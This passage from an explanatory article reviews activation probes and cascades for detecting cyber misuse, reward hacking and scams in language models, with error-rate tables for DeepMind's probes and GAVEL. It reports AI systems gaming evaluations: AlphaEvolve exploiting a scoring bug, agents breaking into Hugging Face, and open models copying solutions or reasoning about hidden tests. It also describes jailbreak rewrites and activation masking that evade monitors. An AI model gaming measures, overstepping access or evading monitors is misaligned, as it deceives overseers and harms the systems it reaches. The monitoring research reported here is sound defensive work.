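score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

Harmless text can no longer dilute the signal, but each extra token raises the risk of a false alarm, as it does when a probe checks a whole reply. In the tests, a MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts.

For most of their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues used a rolling-window probe as a compromise. It moves a ten-token window along the prompt, takes the attention-weighted average of the scores in each window and returns the highest average. With equal weights, a window with one score of 5 and nine of −1 averages −0.4, while a window of ten 2s averages 2. One odd token in a code file is therefore less likely to raise an alarm, and text outside the window can't dilute the score of a harmful passage.

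### Error rates on unfamiliar prompts

The researchers tested the probes on prompts that differed from the training prompts, because a deployed probe has to handle traffic it hasn't seen before. They tested long prompts, conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several messages, and short attacks combined with published jailbreaks. For automated red-teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, and another model checked that the reply was still harmful.

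The table compares probes with two Gemini models instructed to check the prompt for cyber misuse. One of the probes comes from the end of a search in which AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best.

| Detector | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-teaming missed | Overall error |
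|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
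| MultiMax probe | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 5.17% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

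The new designs largely solve the problem of length. The rolling-window probe missed 3.03% of long attacks, compared with 87.88% for the attention probe, even though it was trained only on short prompts. It did much worse on attacks spread over several messages and on rewritten ones. The linear probe with a running average missed the fewest of both, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so its low miss rates came from flagging most conversations about security.

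In the overall error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. Kramár and colleagues report an overall error of 2.04% for Flash and 2.50% for one of their probes, although they write that this probe outperforms all the language models. The published weights and rates give the same ranking but higher errors, about 3.1% for Flash and 3.6% for the probe, perhaps because the researchers combined the test sets differently.

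A probe's design affected its performance more than its random starting point did. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on a separate set of prompts. Selecting the best one typically lowered the overall error by 0.3 percentage points, while moving from the simplest design to the best lowered it by 3.9.

### A cascade with two thresholds

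The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger saving. Its probes looked for conversations that might lead to serious harm, and matched medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the computation. The ratio depends heavily on the size of the model the probe replaces.

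Like Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues made the probe the first stage of a cascade, but they gave it two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score at or below τ_1, flags those that score at or above τ_2, and sends those in between to Flash to classify.

The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when 8% of prompts went to Flash, and sending more raised it. Combining the two detectors can lower the error because they have different strengths. The rolling-window probe missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks than Flash, while Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the probe.

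The cost saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers drew the curve of cost against error from the test results, so its best point may slightly overstate performance. Flash was also prompted with a written instruction, and a classifier fine-tuned for the task, like the ones Anthropic uses, might have been harder to beat.

Google's design also differs from Anthropic's cascade in treating a very high probe score as final, whereas Anthropic gives every probe alarm a second check. This saves computation but leaves false alarms with very high scores uncorrected. The rolling-window probe alone flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, so an operator would have to set τ_2 high if an alarm meant refusing the request.

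### What Google has deployed

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes against cyber misuse that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. AI News reports that DeepMind also uses classifiers and probes to flag risky biological activity in real time, and analyses logs for subtler patterns that automatic filters might miss.

Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to the public in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report from Punto Informatico, describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. The first analyses the request and the conversation, the second uses internal components to catch inputs that only seem harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. The second layer sounds like a probe, but the article doesn't name the technique.

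Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite Nasr and colleagues as a reason to think that doing so may be impossible. Even with a single try at rewriting each attack, Gemini got past the rolling-window probe 42.46% of the time in their automated red-teaming. The researchers see probes as a supplement to other safeguards, including ones that analyze users as well as individual prompts.

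### Detecting a model that cheats

The DeepMind researchers also encountered reward hacking when they used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for generating the rewritten attacks. In early runs, it sometimes found instructions that produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring program counted the missing reply as a successful attack. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing reply as a failure.

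This is reward hacking, the behaviour that Meek and colleagues reduced with an activation cap. It becomes more serious when an AI agent works for hours with access to real systems. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation.

The usual way to catch such behaviour is to have a second language model review the agent's actions and written reasoning. Google's monitor for misaligned behaviour in Gemini 4 Argon uses both. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

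Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting the insides of neural networks, proposes probes instead. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) covers Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models. On three common benchmarks for agents, the researchers found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. Their examples range from copying a solution from memory, against instructions, to recognising an evaluation and reasoning about its hidden tests. The rate depends on how broadly the researchers defined reward hacking, because reasoning about hidden tests, unlike copying a solution, may not be cheating.

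To find a signal of reward hacking, researchers wrote simple examples of code and took the difference between two average activations, the same method that produces a refusal vector. They then searched internet text for passages that scored highly along this direction. One described computer makers who design processors to do well in speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Another described a program that converted aerial photographs into maps and hid information in its output that it would need later. Neither passage is code written to pass a test, which suggests that the direction captures something like gaming a measure.

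Goodfire says that its probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's reasoning, and that the probes work well outside their training data. The company sells software for working with language models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

False alarms matter less on these benchmarks than in everyday use because so many of the attempts involve cheating. If a probe detected 90% of reward hacking and wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, about 95% of its alarms would be correct when half of all attempts involved cheating. If only one attempt in 1,000 did, fewer than 2% would be correct. A developer could therefore rely on the probe during training but find it almost useless for stopping customers' agents.

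Other researchers have used probes to detect reward hacking while a model is writing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a monitor by Wilhelm and colleagues that passes the residual stream through a sparse autoencoder and applies linear probes to the resulting features to estimate the probability of reward hacking at each token. In misaligned models, longer reasoning made the signal stronger. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that activations often reveal reward hacking while the text still looks harmless or ambiguous, and recommends combining probes with a language model that judges the finished answer.

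Attackers, or training against the probe, can make activations look harmless, so the survey's description of the internal signal as "unmaskable" is too strong. A probe's accuracy on ordinary traffic does not measure how well it withstands either.

The right response to an alarm depends on when it comes. Goodfire suggests pausing a run to stop a hack in progress. During training, developers can also use an alarm to find a broken test or an impossible task that encourages cheating, and fix it before they continue. This addresses a cause of the behaviour instead of a single instance, but someone has to investigate the alarms. Goodfire is still researching how much these measures reduce reward hacking.

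### Rules built from named features

An operator can't tell from a single score for "reward hacking" or "cyber misuse" what set off the alarm. GAVEL, which lets an operator write rules such as the phishing rule described earlier, first breaks the model's activity into smaller parts that Rozenfeld and colleagues call cognitive elements. They defined 23 of them, including making a threat, pretending to be human, building trust and discussing payment tools. Like the neuron-pattern monitors for image classifiers, GAVEL reduces activations to a list of ones and zeros, but each entry stands for a named cognitive element.

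It works as follows:

1. For each element, a language model writes a few hundred short examples, such as threatening sentences.
2. The guarded model receives each example with an instruction to think about the element while revising the text. The software records the output of the attention part at several layers for each token the model writes.
3. A small neural network learns to recognise the elements from these activations. It can report several at once.
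4. While the model is in use, the software keeps a list of the elements that have appeared in the conversation and checks it against the rules.

The rule against racist content, for example, is

creating content AND ethnic identity AND (making a threat OR spreading hate speech).

The table applies it to three invented requests.

| Request | Creating content | Ethnic identity | Threat | Hate speech | Result |
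|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An essay about the history of a Chinatown | Yes | Yes | No | No | No alarm |
| A pamphlet attacking an ethnic group | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Alarm |
| A threatening letter to a debtor | Yes | No | Yes | No | No alarm |

A probe trained on examples of racist text might flag the essay because it mentions an ethnic group, but GAVEL's rule requires more than that. The threatening letter gets through because it isn't racist. The operator could add a rule against threats straight away, since the detector already recognises them. To detect an element outside the 23, the operator would need new examples and would have to retrain the detector, but not the guarded model.

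When a rule applies, the system can stop the model, replace the output with a prepared reply or steer the activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection. Their test covered nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, romance scams and conversations that reinforce delusions. For each kind, it had 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The table gives averages for Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations flagged and the share of harmless ones not flagged.

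| Safeguard | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 96% | Below 1% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads text | 93% | 3% |
| Classifier trained on activations for each kind of misuse | 92% | 7% |
| RepBending, a retraining method | 87% | 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69% | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | 69% | 6% |
| CAST | 59% | 60% |

These figures imply that GAVEL detected about 92% of the harmful conversations, and that about 98% of its alarms in this test were correct. The most useful comparison is with the ordinary activation classifier, because both read the same kind of data and differ mainly in how finely they divide it. The retraining methods have no detector, so a detection score may underrate them. The test also favours GAVEL because the same language model, GPT-4.1, wrote both the examples of the elements and the test conversations.

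GAVEL works better across languages than the threshold on the Assistant Axis. Given only English examples, it detected 86–98% of harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin for four kinds of misuse, with false alarm rates of at most 2%. It adds 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral takes to produce a token.

A GPT-4 judge told what to look for did as well as GAVEL on plainly harmful conversations. When Rozenfeld and colleagues padded these with harmless chatter, the judge's detection rate fell to 12% for delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. But such padding targets detectors that read text, and they leave attacks on GAVEL's elements for future work.

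GAVEL raised false alarms more often on ordinary conversations than on the difficult harmless ones. The rate was 8.8% on UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, compared with 0.8% on a collection of everyday dialogues. One possible reason is that the software normally keeps the elements it detects for the whole conversation. If a user asks for a poem and later for help with a phone, the model creates content and then tells the user to click something, which together satisfy the phishing rule. Keeping elements for less time would prevent some of these alarms, but it could miss a scam that develops slowly.
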